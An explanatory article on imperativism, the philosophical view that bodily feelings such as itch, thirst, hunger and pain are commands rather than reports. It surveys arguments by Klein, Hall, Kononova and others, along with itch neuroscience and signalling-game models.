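# Itch, hunger, thirst and breathlessness as commands from the body

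## What it means to call a bodily feeling a command

Imperativism is the view in the philosophy of mind that feelings such as thirst, hunger, itch and pain direct the person who has them to do something, instead of, or as well as, describing the state of the body. Colin Klein (2015) developed the view in his book *What the body commands*, with pain as the main case, and summarised it in a series of guest posts, beginning with *Imperativism* on The Brains Blog (2015). The idea may be much older. Gottlieb and Parvizian (2017) argue in *Cartesian Imperativism* that Descartes held it about pain, thirst and hunger.

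Suppose someone gets thirsty an hour into a walk on a warm day. The walker's mouth is dry, the feeling is mildly unpleasant, and the walker starts thinking about the bottle in the rucksack. The feeling could naturally be put into words as "You are short of water" or as "Drink!" Most people would probably accept both without noticing that the first is a statement and the second an order. Imperativists and their opponents disagree about which of the two, if either, captures what thirst conveys.

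### Feelings that serve the body's balance

Thirst is part of homeostasis, the process that keeps a bodily quantity such as water, salt or temperature within the range that life requires. The French physiologist Claude Bernard observed this constancy and Walter Cannon named it (Mohan Matthen, *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, 2023). The simplest arrangement is a feedback loop with a set point, the value to which the body returns the quantity. When the quantity departs from that value, an error signal starts a correction, such as sweating in an overheated animal or shivering in a chilled one. In "feed-forward" regulation, the body acts before there is any error, as when an animal curls up in cold air while its temperature is still normal.

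Eating requires a decision, unlike sweating or shivering. A barnacle lives on what reaches it, but an animal that moves about has to find food, travel to it and swallow it, which it can't do while hiding from a predator. Matthen therefore argues that energy balance depends on motivation from the start. Hormones act on the brain, the animal becomes hungry, and hunger competes with everything else the animal might do.

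Klein calls such feelings "homeostatic sensations" because they move a creature to act to restore a bodily quantity. On The Brains Blog, he lists hunger, thirst, itch, breathlessness, the felt need to urinate or defecate, and feeling too cold or too hot. He argues that pain belongs with them. Kononova (2025), in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, adds nausea and fatigue.

Itch, hunger, thirst and breathlessness all come from interoception, the sensing of the body's own physiological state. Until two or three decades ago, the word covered only signals from the internal organs, which included a stomach ache but not an itch. Kononova credits the change largely to the neuroscientist Bud Craig, whose anatomical work showed that signals for itch, temperature and skin pain take a different route to the brain from signals for fine touch. The itch, temperature and pain signals reach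 the insular cortex, which also receives signals from the internal organs.

Feeling one's heartbeat is also interoceptive, but it doesn't urge a person to do anything. In one of Kononova's examples, a woman with a family history of heart disease notices that her heart is beating irregularly and becomes frightened. Her fear is unpleasant, but the sensation of the beats is not. Similarly, someone who notices a racing pulse and turns down another coffee is acting on a wish to stay healthy, and without that wish the pulse would not affect what they do. Hunger, by contrast, pushes a dieter towards food regardless of what the dieter wishes.

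### Why study them together?

Kononova argues from this contrast that these feelings form a single class. Thirst, itch and the others have a sensory side, because people feel them in the body; an affective side, or valence, because they are usually unpleasant and sometimes pleasant; and a motivational side, because people feel them as urges towards particular acts. A felt heartbeat has only the sensory side. The urges also don't depend on judgement. An itch moves people to scratch even when they know that scratching will make it worse, and nobody has to work out that an itch is an urge to scratch.

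She explains the character these feelings share by their common function. Only behaviour can meet some needs, and evolution favoured feelings strong enough to produce that behaviour in time. She argues that this account can include itch, even though most scratching today does no good and some of it breaks the skin. A trait can survive even if it helps only occasionally, on her view, much as a fire alarm is worth having even if most of its alarms are false.

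Kononova admits that the boundaries of the class are unclear. A headache does not obviously urge any particular act. People with depersonalisation, a disorder marked by persistent feelings of unreality, report indifference to their pain and hunger, so such feelings may be able to lose their valence. She therefore describes what the feelings "typically" have and treats the class as open to revision. She also prefers the name "homeostatic drives" to "homeostatic sensations", because a heartbeat is, taken literally, a homeostatic sensation too. Others have called much the same group "homeostatic emotions" (Craig) or "primordial emotions" (the physiologist Derek Denton).

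The sensory side is the most doubtful of the shared features. David Armstrong held in 1962 that hunger and thirst are desires, and that stomach pangs and a dry mouth merely accompany them. Matthen agrees about hunger, because people are often hungry at a regular mealtime without any sensation in the stomach. Kononova replies that hunger and the desire to eat must be distinct, because a person can want to eat without being hungry, for instance to avoid offending a host. This doesn't quite answer Matthen, who accepts that hunger is not just any desire to eat and identifies it with the desire that a particular hormonal process produces. Even on his account, hunger keeps its urge and its function, and the argument about commands relies mainly on those.

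### Reports and commands

The content of a mental state is what it conveys, roughly like the meaning of a sentence. Indicative content describes how things are and has correctness conditions, the circumstances that make it right or wrong. Kononova's example, "This kettle is blue", is true if the kettle is blue and false if it isn't. Imperative content specifies what is to be done and has satisfaction conditions instead. "Boil this blue kettle!" is satisfied if somebody boils the kettle and unsatisfied if nobody does, but it makes no sense to call it false.

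The walker's thirst could be a report, "You are short of water", which is correct if the walker's body lacks water, whatever the walker then does. It could instead be a command, "Drink!", which is satisfied if the walker drinks, whether or not the body lacks water. A drug might make people thirsty when they have plenty of water in them. If thirst is a report, their feeling would be mistaken. If thirst is a command, the feeling would not be mistaken, but obeying it would do them no good.

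A command can still provide information. Someone who hears "Open the window!" can infer that the window is shut, though the speaker said it to get the window opened. In Kononova's account of Klein's view, people learn about their bodies from thirst in this indirect way. Commands can also presuppose something false, as "Close the door!" does in a room with no door. On The Brains Blog, Klein uses this to explain pain in a missing hand, which is misleading because there is no hand to protect, but is not false.

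Thirst comes in degrees, so an account that treats it as a command must explain how commands can vary in intensity. In *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, Klein and Martínez offer a model for pain that they think holds for imperatives generally. They start by treating a command's content as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might go, in which somebody carries it out. This set alone can't distinguish two meanings of "Raise money for Oxfam!", "raise any amount" and "the more the better", because the same worlds satisfy both. So they add a ranking of worlds from better to worse, and a command's intensity lies in this weighting. Intensity need not match the size of anything in the body, which they see as an advantage because the pain of an unchanged injury can rise and fall through the day.

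Philosophers have taken three main positions on which kind of content these feelings have.

Indicativism is the view that the feelings report states of the body. Armstrong, George Pitcher and Michael Tye defended it for pain, and Brendan Ritchie and Peter Carruthers defended it for interoceptive experience in general. Pure imperativism is the view that the feelings are only commands. Klein wrote on The Brains Blog that he knew of no other pure imperativist. Mixed views hold that the feelings are partly commands. Bain's (2017) *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands* places Richard Hall and Manolo Martínez in this group, and Kononova recommends a mixed view with more than one layer of content.

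On the simplest mixed view, a bodily feeling is what Ruth Millikan called a pushmi-pullyu representation, a single representation that both reports a state of affairs and directs a response to it. The reports in the table are based on the bodily states that Kononova suggests on the indicativist's behalf, and the commands are based on her summary of Klein.

| Feeling | As a report | As a command |
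|---|---|---|
| Thirst | "You are short of water" | "Drink!" |
| Hunger | "You are short of energy" | "Eat!" |
| Itch | "Your skin is irritated here" | "Scratch here!" |
| Breathlessness | "You are short of oxygen" | "Breathe in!" |
| Full bladder | "Your bladder is full" | "Urinate!" |

Matthen takes none of the three positions. He holds that hunger is a desire, and that a desire gives the person who has it a reason to eat just by occurring, whereas a command gives a reason only to someone who accepts the authority behind it.

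### Klein's argument from function

Klein's main reason for treating these feelings as commands is their function. On The Brains Blog, he describes an animal that is thirsty and even more hungry, but there is a lion at the berries. A reflex would be useless here because it happens as soon as something triggers it. Because hunger and thirst are conscious, the animal can rank them and plan around them, so it drinks at the river and returns to the berries later.

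Hunger is harder to ignore than a notice such as a dashboard warning light, which a driver can disregard for weeks. The urge to eat persists even after the animal has decided to wait. Klein thinks this is useful, since an animal that could dismiss its hunger at will might never eat. As Bain summarises the book, homeostatic sensations leave some choice about when and how to act, but not about whether to act. Klein thinks this distinguishes them from both ordinary desires and reflexes.

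Commands seem to have the right features, since they specify what to do and leave the details to the recipient. Bain repeats the book's comparison to two people moving furniture. When something slips, "Drop your end!" is more useful than a description of the problem.

Martínez's *Pain as Reasons* models how such commands could compete. Each urge, pain or intention has a ranking of the possible outcomes and a weight between 0 and 1. The distance K between two rankings is the number of pairs of outcomes that they put in opposite orders. The agent acts on the ranking R that minimizes the sum of wᵢ × K(Rᵢ, R), where Rᵢ is the ranking that belongs to each urge, pain or intention and wᵢ is its weight. This is the ranking that conflicts least with them overall, with heavier ones counting for more.

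To use invented numbers for the animal at the river, hunger might favour "berries first" with a weight of 0.5, while thirst (0.3) and fear of the lion (0.4) favour "river first". Going to the river first goes against a weight of 0.5, and going to the berries first goes against 0.7, so the animal drinks first. Hunger still counts, though, and if the lion leaves before the animal has drunk, the animal will go to the berries first, because hunger's 0.5 outweighs thirst's 0.3. Martínez adds that people have a good deal of control over the weight of an intention, such as a plan to study all night, but very little over the weight of a toothache or of sleepiness. On this model, then, a person can act against an urge but can't stop it from counting, and Klein's argument requires both.

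The argument gives good grounds for thinking that hunger and thirst direct action, but it does less to show that they do so by being commands. Klein's complaint about mere signals is that one can always ignore them, but one can ignore commands too. Kononova quotes an example from an earlier paper by Bain, in which a five-year-old orders a parent to bed without dinner and the parent feels no urge to go. In a later post in The Brains Blog's *Imperativism* series, Klein answers that people accept the body's authority because they care about their bodies. That may be right, but then part of the motivation comes from the caring and not from the command.

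The argument also does not rule out that the feeling contains a report as well as a command. Kononova points out that the brain needs accurate measurements of the body because it regulates many of the same quantities automatically, and she concludes that the feelings are unlikely to be pure commands. This is suggestive at most, since the brain could make the measurements without including them in the feeling. Her objection to pure indicativism is stronger. If thirst and a felt heartbeat were both only reports, their content would not explain why only thirst urges us to act.

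### From pain to the whole class

Klein's earlier papers were about pain alone. His 2015 book, as Bain notes, set pain within a general account of homeostatic sensations. The link is again their function. Pain is a rather poor detector of damage, since it can come before an injury, outlast it, or occur without one. Yet people who cannot feel pain die young, and on Klein's reading they die mostly from the build-up of small strains and wounds that they never rest. They lack the urge to stay off a bad ankle, for example. Pain therefore works like thirst. When the body is under threat, the feeling moves the person towards a certain kind of act, which removes the threat.

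The commands differ in detail. On The Brains Blog, Klein gives pain the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!", where B is a body part, E is a kind of action, and P is a ranking that captures how intense the pain is. The pain of a sprained ankle, for example, is a command to keep the ankle from bearing weight. Itch also concerns a place on the body, but the command is to scratch it. Hunger, as Klein and Martínez describe it, commands eating and isn't directed at a particular body part. Klein also argues that all these feelings are commands because each has many different causes but calls for one kind of response.

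A reader of the first post on The Brains Blog asked what the rules are for assigning content to a feeling, since it seems too easy to make up a content that fits, and different people make up different ones. Klein replied that one has to look at the feeling's biological role and the conditions under which it breaks down, and try to give a coherent account of both. If that can't be done, he said, one should give up the assumption that the feeling has content.

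## Itch: the command to scratch here

Itch is the easiest bodily feeling to match with a command. Hardly anyone disagrees that an itch urges them to scratch, but people would probably disagree about what a headache urges them to do. In *A Chronic Itch* (2023), Brian Kim gives the usual definition of itch as an uncomfortable sensation on the skin that causes a desire to scratch. The definition of pain he sets beside it mentions suffering, illness and injury, but no particular act.

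In 2008, the philosopher Richard Hall built a theory on the connection between itching and scratching, which he thought feels conceptual. *The Imperative View of Pain* (Bain, 2011) describes his claim as one about which behaviour is appropriate a priori, meaning that we can know it without gathering evidence, whereas people had to discover that mosquitoes spread malaria. By contrast, someone who sees a large cube might walk round it or sit on it, depending on what they want, and neither act suits the look of the cube better than the other.

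If an itch is a command to scratch, a person can still disobey it. *Scratching an Itch* (Irvin 2008) retells a story from Elizabeth Gilbert's memoir, in which mosquitoes disturb Gilbert's meditation in India until she decides to stop reacting to them. Her meditation deepens, and she comes away with many red welts. She doesn't scratch, but scratching is still the act that suits her itches.

### Hall's theory

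Hall explains the tie between itching and scratching by giving the itch a content, the order "Scratch!" Scratching suits an itch as opening a window suits "Open the window!", because the order specifies the act. As Bain reads him, the order comes from a subpersonal system, one that works below the level of the person's own thinking, much as the visual system supplies descriptions.

Hall calls this content intentional but not, strictly speaking, representational. A mental state is intentional if it is directed at something, as a belief about Paris is directed at Paris. The belief also describes Paris, rightly or wrongly. The command "Scratch!" is directed at an act but describes nothing, so an itch has imperative content and no indicative content. Hall's account of pain is mixed, because he thinks a pain can combine an order with a report of what is happening in the body.

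The theory also removes a puzzle about how itches feel. Some philosophers hope to explain every mental state by its content, but an itch has a strong feel that doesn't seem to be about anything. One response is to accept non-intentional "qualia", felt qualities that have no content. Hall doesn't need them if the feel of an itch comes from the order to scratch, because that order is the itch's content.

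Hall leaves open what makes the content an order. Perhaps the brain's code includes an explicit marker for commands, or perhaps a signal counts as a command because of its functional role, meaning where it comes from, where it goes and how the brain processes it. He points out that the same question arises for vision, since something must also make a visual experience a description. That is fair, but the functional answer creates a problem for him. If a signal is an order to scratch just because it tends to produce scratching, then calling it an order doesn't do much to explain why people scratch.

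### Armstrong's earlier account

Hall named D. M. Armstrong as one philosopher who had not neglected the link between sensations and acts. In *Bodily Sensations* (1962), Armstrong argued that sensations are impressions that something physical is happening in the body. He held that these impressions, like visual ones, can be mistaken, and that some come with an attitude towards the impression itself.

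By Armstrong's definition, which Kononova quotes, a person with an itch feels a disturbance of the body's normal state at some place, immediately dislikes that feeling, and has an impulse to remove the disturbance by rubbing or scratching. For Armstrong, then, an itch is a report plus a reaction, and scratching belongs to the reaction. Hall instead makes scratching part of the itch's content.

There are reasons to prefer Hall's arrangement. Armstrong makes dislike part of every itch, but Irvin says that some of hers have a pleasant aspect. Bain also raises a familiar worry about accounts that explain a pain's unpleasantness by the sufferer's wish for it to stop, which is that people surely want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant. Hall himself defended such an account in 1989, before he became an imperativist. Still, moving the act into the content doesn't explain unpleasantness either,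 since plenty of orders are not unpleasant to receive.

Armstrong also distinguished bodily sensations, such as itches and pains, which have a felt location, from bodily feelings, such as hunger, thirst and fatigue, which do not. Kononova doubts that the line is so sharp. Itches can be highly diffuse during drug withdrawal, and some pains spread over the whole body, while people often feel hunger in the stomach and fatigue in particular muscles. Armstrong could reply that location is essential to an itch but incidental to hunger. This seems right at least for the itch of a mosquito bite, since it would be very strange to have such an itch without knowing where to scratch.

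### Where is an itch?

Philosophy Now's *Where Is My Itch* uses a mosquito bite on the leg to raise the question of where an itch is. The itch is obviously on the leg, because the bump is there and scratching there brings relief, and it comes along when the sufferer goes to the bathroom for ointment. But an itch is also a content of consciousness, and philosophers often deny that such contents have a location in space.

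Imperativists can explain the felt location without placing a mental object in the skin. The command is to scratch a certain place, so the itch feels as if it is in that place. Klein makes the general point that people locate a command in the part of the body that it concerns. In Kononova's quotation from his book, the body's order is "protect there!", but to the person it feels as if the region itself were asking for protection. Kononova rejects this as an account of all the bodily feelings, but she accepts that it works for itches. (It works less well for thirst, whose location is in dispute.)

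Irvin mentions an itch on the sole of a foot in a high lace-up boot. The wearer can't scratch it without unlacing the boot, yet the itch stays on the sole. So the felt location can't depend on where the person is able to scratch at that moment. It has to be the place the command specifies, whether or not anyone can carry the command out. Irvin also describes itches that seem to migrate as one tries to scratch them. An imperativist would presumably treat these as a series of commands, each specifying a new place.

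An itch felt away from its cause is a harder case. Irvin reports that in about 20 per cent of people, a stimulus on one part of the body can produce an itch on a completely different part. If an itch is a report of irritation at the place where it is felt, such an itch gets the place wrong. If it is a command to scratch there, it isn't wrong about anything, but obeying it won't remove the irritant. Both descriptions fit the facts, and we lack evidence about whether scratching the itchy place relieves these itches as well as it relieves ordinary ones.

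Suppose a man who has lost his left foot feels an itch on its sole. He can't obey the command "Scratch your left sole!" Klein discusses phantom pain rather than phantom itch, but his answer applies to both. On The Brains Blog, he argues that an order can be intelligible even when nobody can carry it out, and that people may feel moved to try even when they know they can't succeed. He adds that friends who served in the army describe impossible orders as an especially unpleasant part of boot camp.

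Klein says that the content of an itch is an order, not a statement about what one ought to do. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so it would be very odd to tell someone without a left foot, "You ought to scratch your left sole." The order "Scratch your left sole!" doesn't imply that the person can do it.

The missing foot does show that the "here" in "Scratch here!" must be a place on the brain's map of the body, not in the actual body. That map can be out of date. But using a map to address an order is different from asserting that the map is accurate, just as a letter sent to a demolished house need not say anything false. This is a reply to an indicativist who might argue that the map is a description, so the itch has some indicative content after all.

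Location is only part of how an itch feels. Irvin distinguishes tickling, prickling, crawling and achy itches. Klein explains the different qualities of pain by the kinds of protection they command, and one could try the same with itch. Irvin notes that the responses itches demand vary in pressure, duration, implement and the size of the area. A crawling itch might command a quick brush of the hand, for example, and a deep one a hard scrape.

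Irvin observes that an itch often feels more intense when the person thinks an insect is causing it. An imperativist can say that this belief raises the command's priority, while an indicativist can say that the itch now includes something like "There is a bug on you". The indicativist account seems at least as natural, though the thought about the bug could easily be separate from the itch.

### From the skin to the brain

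For much of the twentieth century, researchers thought of itch as a weak form of pain. According to Kim, Max von Frey came to this view in 1922 after he pricked skin with tiny spicules and noticed that an itch followed the pain. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Itch, "Itchy Skin," and Tickle Sensations*, which Graham, Goodell and Wolff submitted in 1950, begins with evidence for much the same idea. Edward Titchener, for instance, had explored the skin with a fine hair and found points that itched when stimulated weakly and hurt when stimulated more strongly.

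If itch were only weak pain, imperativists would have had a problem, though not one that refuted their view. They hold that pain commands people to protect a part of the body and that itch commands them to scratch it. A change in the strength of a single signal would then have to turn one command into nearly its opposite.

That view did not last, because researchers found a series of receptors specific to itch, which extend from the nerves outside the spinal cord into the cord. The nerves with these receptors also convey pain to some degree, but itch still has its own mechanism, which Kim describes.

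An itch usually starts with an irritant in the skin, such as histamine around a mosquito bite. In inflamed skin, cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, can also act directly on sensory nerves. The nerve fibres carry the signal to the spinal cord, where they excite interneurons, which connect other nerve cells. Projection neurons then send the signal to the brain, and the person feels an itch.

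The spinal cord also contains inhibitory interneurons, which can reduce the signal before it travels up to the brain. Scratching suppresses the itch by stimulating touch and pain fibres. Kim compares this to the gate control theory of pain, in which cells in the spinal cord control how much of a signal reaches the brain. The brain can also limit the signal at the spinal cord. Many patients say they can ignore an itch while concentrating hard, and that it troubles them more at bedtime.

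Scratching therefore relieves an itch by interfering with the signal, and other kinds of interference also work. Kim's patients use ice packs and hair dryers on high heat, and people with eczema sometimes hurt themselves so much to stop the itch that they no longer feel the pain. A first-person account in The Atlantic describes a train journey during which the writer's ankles itched and were hard to scratch through jeans. In desperation, the writer scratched their scalp, which didn't itch, and the itching somehow eased.

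If the itch's content is "Scratch here!", the author disobeyed it and got relief anyway. This doesn't refute Hall, because a command can lapse without being obeyed, as when a parent tells a child to tidy a room but forgets about it when the phone rings. But it does make relief poor evidence that somebody has satisfied a command.

### Scratching an itch and resting an ankle

Maura Tumulty argued against Klein that if pain is a command like itch, then obeying it should have a similar effect. Scratching an itch makes it go away, but a broken ankle still throbs when you keep your weight off it, as the pain supposedly commands. Tumulty concluded that pain differs from itch, hunger and thirst in a way that imperativists can't explain.

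Klein answered her in *Response to Tumulty on Pain and Imperatives* (2010). He later described pain's command as an order to keep a body part from some kind of action, which could explain the difference between itch and pain. One act completes the order "Shut the door!", but "Keep the door shut!" is a standing order, which a person can obey all afternoon without finishing. On this reading, "Scratch here!" is also an order that one act can complete, while "Keep that ankle from bearing weight!" is a standing order. The ankle needs protection for weeks, so an order that ended after the first minute of rest would be of little use.

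That answer seems good but incomplete. The ankle's throbbing is no more puzzling than a guard's orders still applying after an hour of guarding. But the answer doesn't explain why the pain should throb even while the person is lying still and doesn't intend to get up, though perhaps people need repeated reminders of a standing order. The biology also weakens Tumulty's contrast, because an itch stops after scratching partly because scratching blocks its signal, which would happen whether the signal was a command or a report.

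Tumulty also objected that some pains occur in organs people can't control. Kidney stones hurt badly, but nobody can move a kidney at will, so there seems to be no action for the pain to forbid. This kind of objection was a particular problem for Klein's first version of imperativism, which treated pains as orders to limit movement. He says on The Brains Blog that this was one reason he switched to orders to protect. The objection is less of a problem for imperativism about itch, since most itches are on skin that people can reach with a hand or a tool.

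### Catching an itch by watching

People can itch without an irritant, and they often start to itch when they see someone else scratching. In a 2012 experiment, Holle and colleagues showed participants 20-second films of a person scratching an arm or the upper chest. Control films showed a person tapping the same places, so both included a movement and a touch. The films showed the person only from the neck down, to keep facial expressions out of view. Participants reported more itchiness after the scratching films. Some watched in a brain scanner, under instructions not to scratch, and others watched outside it in front of a video camera.

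Ward, Burckhardt and Holle (2013), in *Contagious scratching*, re-examined the videotapes to find out exactly what the watchers had copied. Two raters coded whether each person scratched or merely touched themselves, which hand they used, and where the hand went. A third rater settled disagreements. The second and third raters did not know which film the person had been watching.

Viewers were more likely to scratch during the scratching films, but the difference was borderline. The paper reports a chi-squared value of 3.81 as significant at the 5 per cent level, although the usual threshold for a two-by-two comparison is 3.84. Viewers used their left and right hands about equally, regardless of which hand they had seen. Although the films showed scratching only on arms and chests, viewers mostly scratched their faces and hair.

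Ward and colleagues think that people catch the feeling of itch. They don't seem to be copying the movement, because then they would probably scratch their arms. The scans offer some support for this view. The scratching films activated many of the regions that a histamine itch activates, and the anterior insula, which is involved in emotion and in sensing the body, was the only region to stay active throughout. Contagious itch differs from the response to seeing someone else in pain or being touched, where people who feel something tend to feel it in the matching part of their own body.

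In Discover's *Dr. Itch*, the neurologist Anne Louise Oaklander had made a more general suggestion involving mirror neurons, cells that respond to other people's experiences as well as one's own. She said she was speculating, but that there are obvious evolutionary reasons to respond to something harming someone else. This reasoning would fit parasites, which spread between people who are close together. In a separate experiment that Ward and colleagues describe, pictures of bugs on skin tended to be more effective than pictures of scratching.

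For Hall, a contagious itch is an order to scratch that has nothing to do with the state of the skin. For an indicativist, it is a false report of irritation, or possibly a sensible warning that some irritation is likely. The experiment can't show which account is right. Nor does it show that an itch is felt where the scratching is to be done. The watchers had itches and scratched their heads, but the raters recorded only where they scratched, not where they felt an itch. According to the paper, people also touch their faces a lot when they are anxious or thinking hard, so some of the scratching may not have been a response to an itch.

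### When scratching does harm

According to Kim, about 20 per cent of people have chronic itch, which doctors define as itch lasting more than six weeks. It can come from eczema or psoriasis, but also from kidney disease, liver failure or lymphoma, and sometimes the nerves produce it spontaneously. For many of these people, scratching brings only a moment of relief before the itch returns.

An itch may come back worse after scratching. Oaklander says in Discover that a person who keeps scratching will eventually damage the skin. Damaged skin becomes inflamed, the inflammation releases more of the cytokines that excite itch nerves, and the person scratches again. Doctors call this the itch-scratch cycle.

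The worst case in this literature is a patient the surgeon Atul Gawande called M. in "The Itch", his 2008 article for *The New Yorker*. After shingles, M. had a relentless itch on her scalp, and she eventually scratched through her skull. Some readers thought this was impossible. In *Dr. Gawande Answers Questions About The Itch* (2008), he said that her doctors had thought so too, and had suspected that she used something metal. The doctors gradually worked out that bacteria had entered through the open wound and infected the bone, softening it enough for her to scratch through it little by little.

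If an itch is a command to scratch, M. obeyed it again and again, and by that standard nothing was wrong. Kononova makes a similar objection about chronic pain. She argues that commands can't misrepresent anything, so a pure imperativist has to treat the pain of fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain without apparent damage, as no less normal than the pain of a burn. An indicativist can at least say that the pain is false.

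"Your skin is irritated here" may have been false when M.'s itch began, if the fault was in her nerves, but it became true once she had scratched the skin open. Her itch was still just as pathological, so falsehood can't be all that was wrong with it.

Klein blames the system that produces the commands. On The Brains Blog, he compares his position to Descartes's and says that even the most useful system of bodily feelings will sometimes misfire, because evolved systems are messy. Why anyone should obey such a command is a separate question. When a reader there suggested looking at other feelings that nobody can satisfy, Klein replied that his book discusses pathological itches only briefly, relying mostly on Gawande's article.

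His answer deals with Kononova's complaint better than she allows, since the system can give an order that it should not have given. But this requires an account of when the system should give the order to scratch. The obvious suggestion is that it should do so when something on the skin needs removing, which is very close to what an indicativist says an itch reports. Klein would reply that itches have too many different causes for any single report to cover.

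One of Kim's patients, whom he calls John, had scratched day and night for two years and had seen eight physicians. When John mentioned that his navel was particularly itchy, Kim's team scraped the skin there because scabies mites like to hide in such places. They found a mite under the microscope and prescribed an antiparasitic drug. The location of the itch had helped them find the mites, which scratching had not removed.

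## Nausea, fatigue and sleepiness: does each feeling call for one action?

Klein's main argument for pure imperativism is that itches have too many kinds of cause to be reports of any one thing, but people respond to nearly all itches in the same way. Fleas, grass seeds and dry skin have little in common, but people scratch the itches that each of them causes. Klein thinks the other homeostatic sensations follow the same pattern. Kononova quotes a passage from his book in which he asks what causes thirst and answers, "Needing to drink."

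Kononova sets out the argument in three steps:

1. A mental state has indicative content if it matches a specific type of state of the world, and imperative content if it matches a specific type of action.
2. Homeostatic sensations match specific types of action, but they do not match specific types of bodily event.
3. So homeostatic sensations have imperative content and no indicative content.

She accepts the rule for assigning content. What she denies is that the feelings match actions better than they match bodily events.

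Klein's evidence about causes mostly concerns the poor match between pain and damage. In 1946, Beecher reported that 32 per cent of more than 200 wounded soldiers in a field hospital had no pain. In 1982, Melzack, Wall and Ty found that 37 per cent of 138 emergency patients had felt none at the time of their injury. Kononova is unconvinced by either study. Beecher asked, "As you lie there, are you having any pain?", so a soldier whose wound hurt only when he moved could truthfully have said no, and the emergency patients did feel pain later. She adds that late pain is just as much a problem for imperativists, since a badly injured person needs to protect the wound at once. That seems right, so these two studies don't favour either side.

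### A sender, a signal and a receiver

The rule that content follows the better match comes from signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In the basic model, as *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes it, a sender sees the state of the world but can only produce signs. A receiver sees only the signs but can act in ways that matter to both of them. The sender has a rule for turning states into signs, the receiver has a rule for turning signs into acts, and both do better when the act suits the state.

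According to *A model of interaction semantics* (2020), Lewis called a signal indicative, or a "signal-that", if it related mainly to the sender's state, and imperative, or a "signal-to", if it related mainly to the receiver's act. He called a signal "neutral" if it related to both.

Most work on sender-receiver games concerns communication between animals or people. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply them within a single body, where the sender is whatever system monitors the body and the receiver is whatever system controls behaviour. They conclude that pain is predominantly imperative, which is weaker than Klein's claim that it is purely imperative.

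A made-up example shows how the two kinds of signal differ. Suppose an itch can have four causes and scratching is the best response to all of them, while the sound of rain on the roof has only one cause but the best response to it depends on what else is going on.

| What is happening | Signal | Best act |
|---|---|---|
| A flea on the skin | Itch | Scratch |
| An ant on the skin | Itch | Scratch |
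| A grass seed on the skin | Itch | Scratch |
| A loose hair on the skin | Itch | Scratch |
| Rain, with washing on the line | Patter on the roof | Bring in the washing |
| Rain, with a skylight open | Patter on the roof | Shut the skylight |
| Rain, just before a walk | Patter on the roof | Find an umbrella |
| Rain, in the middle of the night | Patter on the roof | Go back to sleep |

An itch works as a command because someone who feels it knows to scratch, even without knowing what is on their skin. The patter of rain works as a report, since people who hear it learn that it is raining but still have to work out what to do.

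Brian Skyrms made this measurable in 2010. He identified the information in a signal with the way it changes probabilities, and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) distinguishes the information a signal carries about states from the information it carries about acts. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, use this distinction to argue that pleasant and unpleasant feelings have imperative content. They rely on an "Informational Asymmetry Principle", for which they refer to Martínez and Klein's paper and to earlier work by Zollman. The principle compares how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the world with how much it reduces uncertainty about behaviour. The usual measure is mutual information, which for signals M and states S is

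I(M;S) = Σ P(m,s) × log₂[P(s|m) ÷ P(s)]

Here P(s) is the probability of a state before the signal arrives, P(s|m) is its probability afterwards, and P(m,s) is the probability of the signal and the state occurring together. The sum covers every pair of signal and state. Replacing states with acts gives I(M;A). If I(M;A) is larger than I(M;S), the signal has only imperative content. If I(M;S) is larger, it has only indicative content. If they are equal, it has both kinds and is called a pushmi-pullyu representation. Martínez and Barlassina treat this comparison as good but fallible evidence about content, not as a definition.

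Suppose there is nothing on the skin half the time, and the four irritants are equally likely the rest of the time. The uncertainty about what is on the skin is then 2 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Knowing whether there is an itch halves this to an average of 1 bit. It also removes all of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the person will scratch. If it rains half the time and the four contexts are equally likely, the patter removes all the uncertainty about the weather but only half the uncertainty about what the person will do.

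Measured in bits, however, the itch carries as much information about the skin as about scratching, 1 bit in each case. A signal that depends only on the state can never carry more bits about acts than about states. So in this simple case, the itch counts as a command only if one compares the share of uncertainty it removes about each. Martínez and Barlassina's own examples avoid the problem because the feelings in them also depend on other things, such as a person's tendency to discount future rewards, and this dependence reduces what the feelings reveal about the world.

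*A model of interaction semantics* objects to measuring meaning in this way. Its example is two different characters that each carry 1 bit of information about someone's actions. The number is the same whatever the characters mean. The objection is fair, and it limits what imperativists can do with the measure. The measure may show that nausea is a command, but not which command it is.

### Feeling cold and needing to urinate

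Feeling cold fits the imperativist's pattern well. A person who feels cold may put on a jumper, shut a window or move closer to the fire. All of these make the person warmer, and Klein can leave the choice between them to the person.

Martínez and Barlassina rely on a 1976 study by Mower in which people rated how pleasant different temperatures felt. Cold was pleasant to people who were too hot and unpleasant to people who were too cold, and the reverse was true of warmth. A rating of "pleasant" therefore gave almost no information about either temperature on its own, whether the stimulus's or the body's. Other research shows that these feelings strongly affect what people do to warm up or cool down, so Martínez and Barlassina conclude that the feelings are commands.

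They consider the reply that pleasantness is a report that the combination of body temperature and stimulus temperature is good for the body. They reject it because the combination is only a list of two cases, a cold body with a warm stimulus or a hot body with a cold one. But an ordinary description covers both cases: the stimulus is bringing the body back towards its normal temperature. If pleasantness is a report of that, it has a single subject after all. The study is also about how pleasant temperatures are, which is different from how hot or cold someone feels, since somebody can enjoy a cold swim while feeling cold.

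The urge to urinate has an even more uniform response. It can make someone leave a film they are enjoying to use the toilet. However, its cause is just as uniform, normally a full bladder. By the Informational Asymmetry Principle, a feeling with one cause and one response has both kinds of content. The urge to urinate is therefore good evidence that some feelings are commands, but poor evidence that they are only commands.

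Kononova says that temperature feelings, nausea and bladder fullness show no obvious mismatch with what is happening in the body. This is a little too generous to the indicativist, since she mentions elsewhere that the urge to urinate can persist just after urinating, and that nausea can come and go without apparent cause. But a feeling can be occasionally wrong and still be a report.

### Nausea

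Klein's argument depends on a feeling having varied causes, and nausea does. People feel sick after eating bad oysters, on rough seas and in early pregnancy, and it is hard to see what single bodily state the feeling could be a report of.

Kononova points out that nausea makes people vomit but also stops them from eating, and these are two different kinds of behaviour. The command "Empty your stomach!" could cover both, since someone who stops eating lets the stomach empty downwards. She replies that this doesn't fit mild nausea, which may involve only some discomfort and a lack of appetite, while severe nausea brings an almost uncontrollable urge to vomit. If the behaviour changes with the severity of the feeling, she argues, the feeling can't be a single command.

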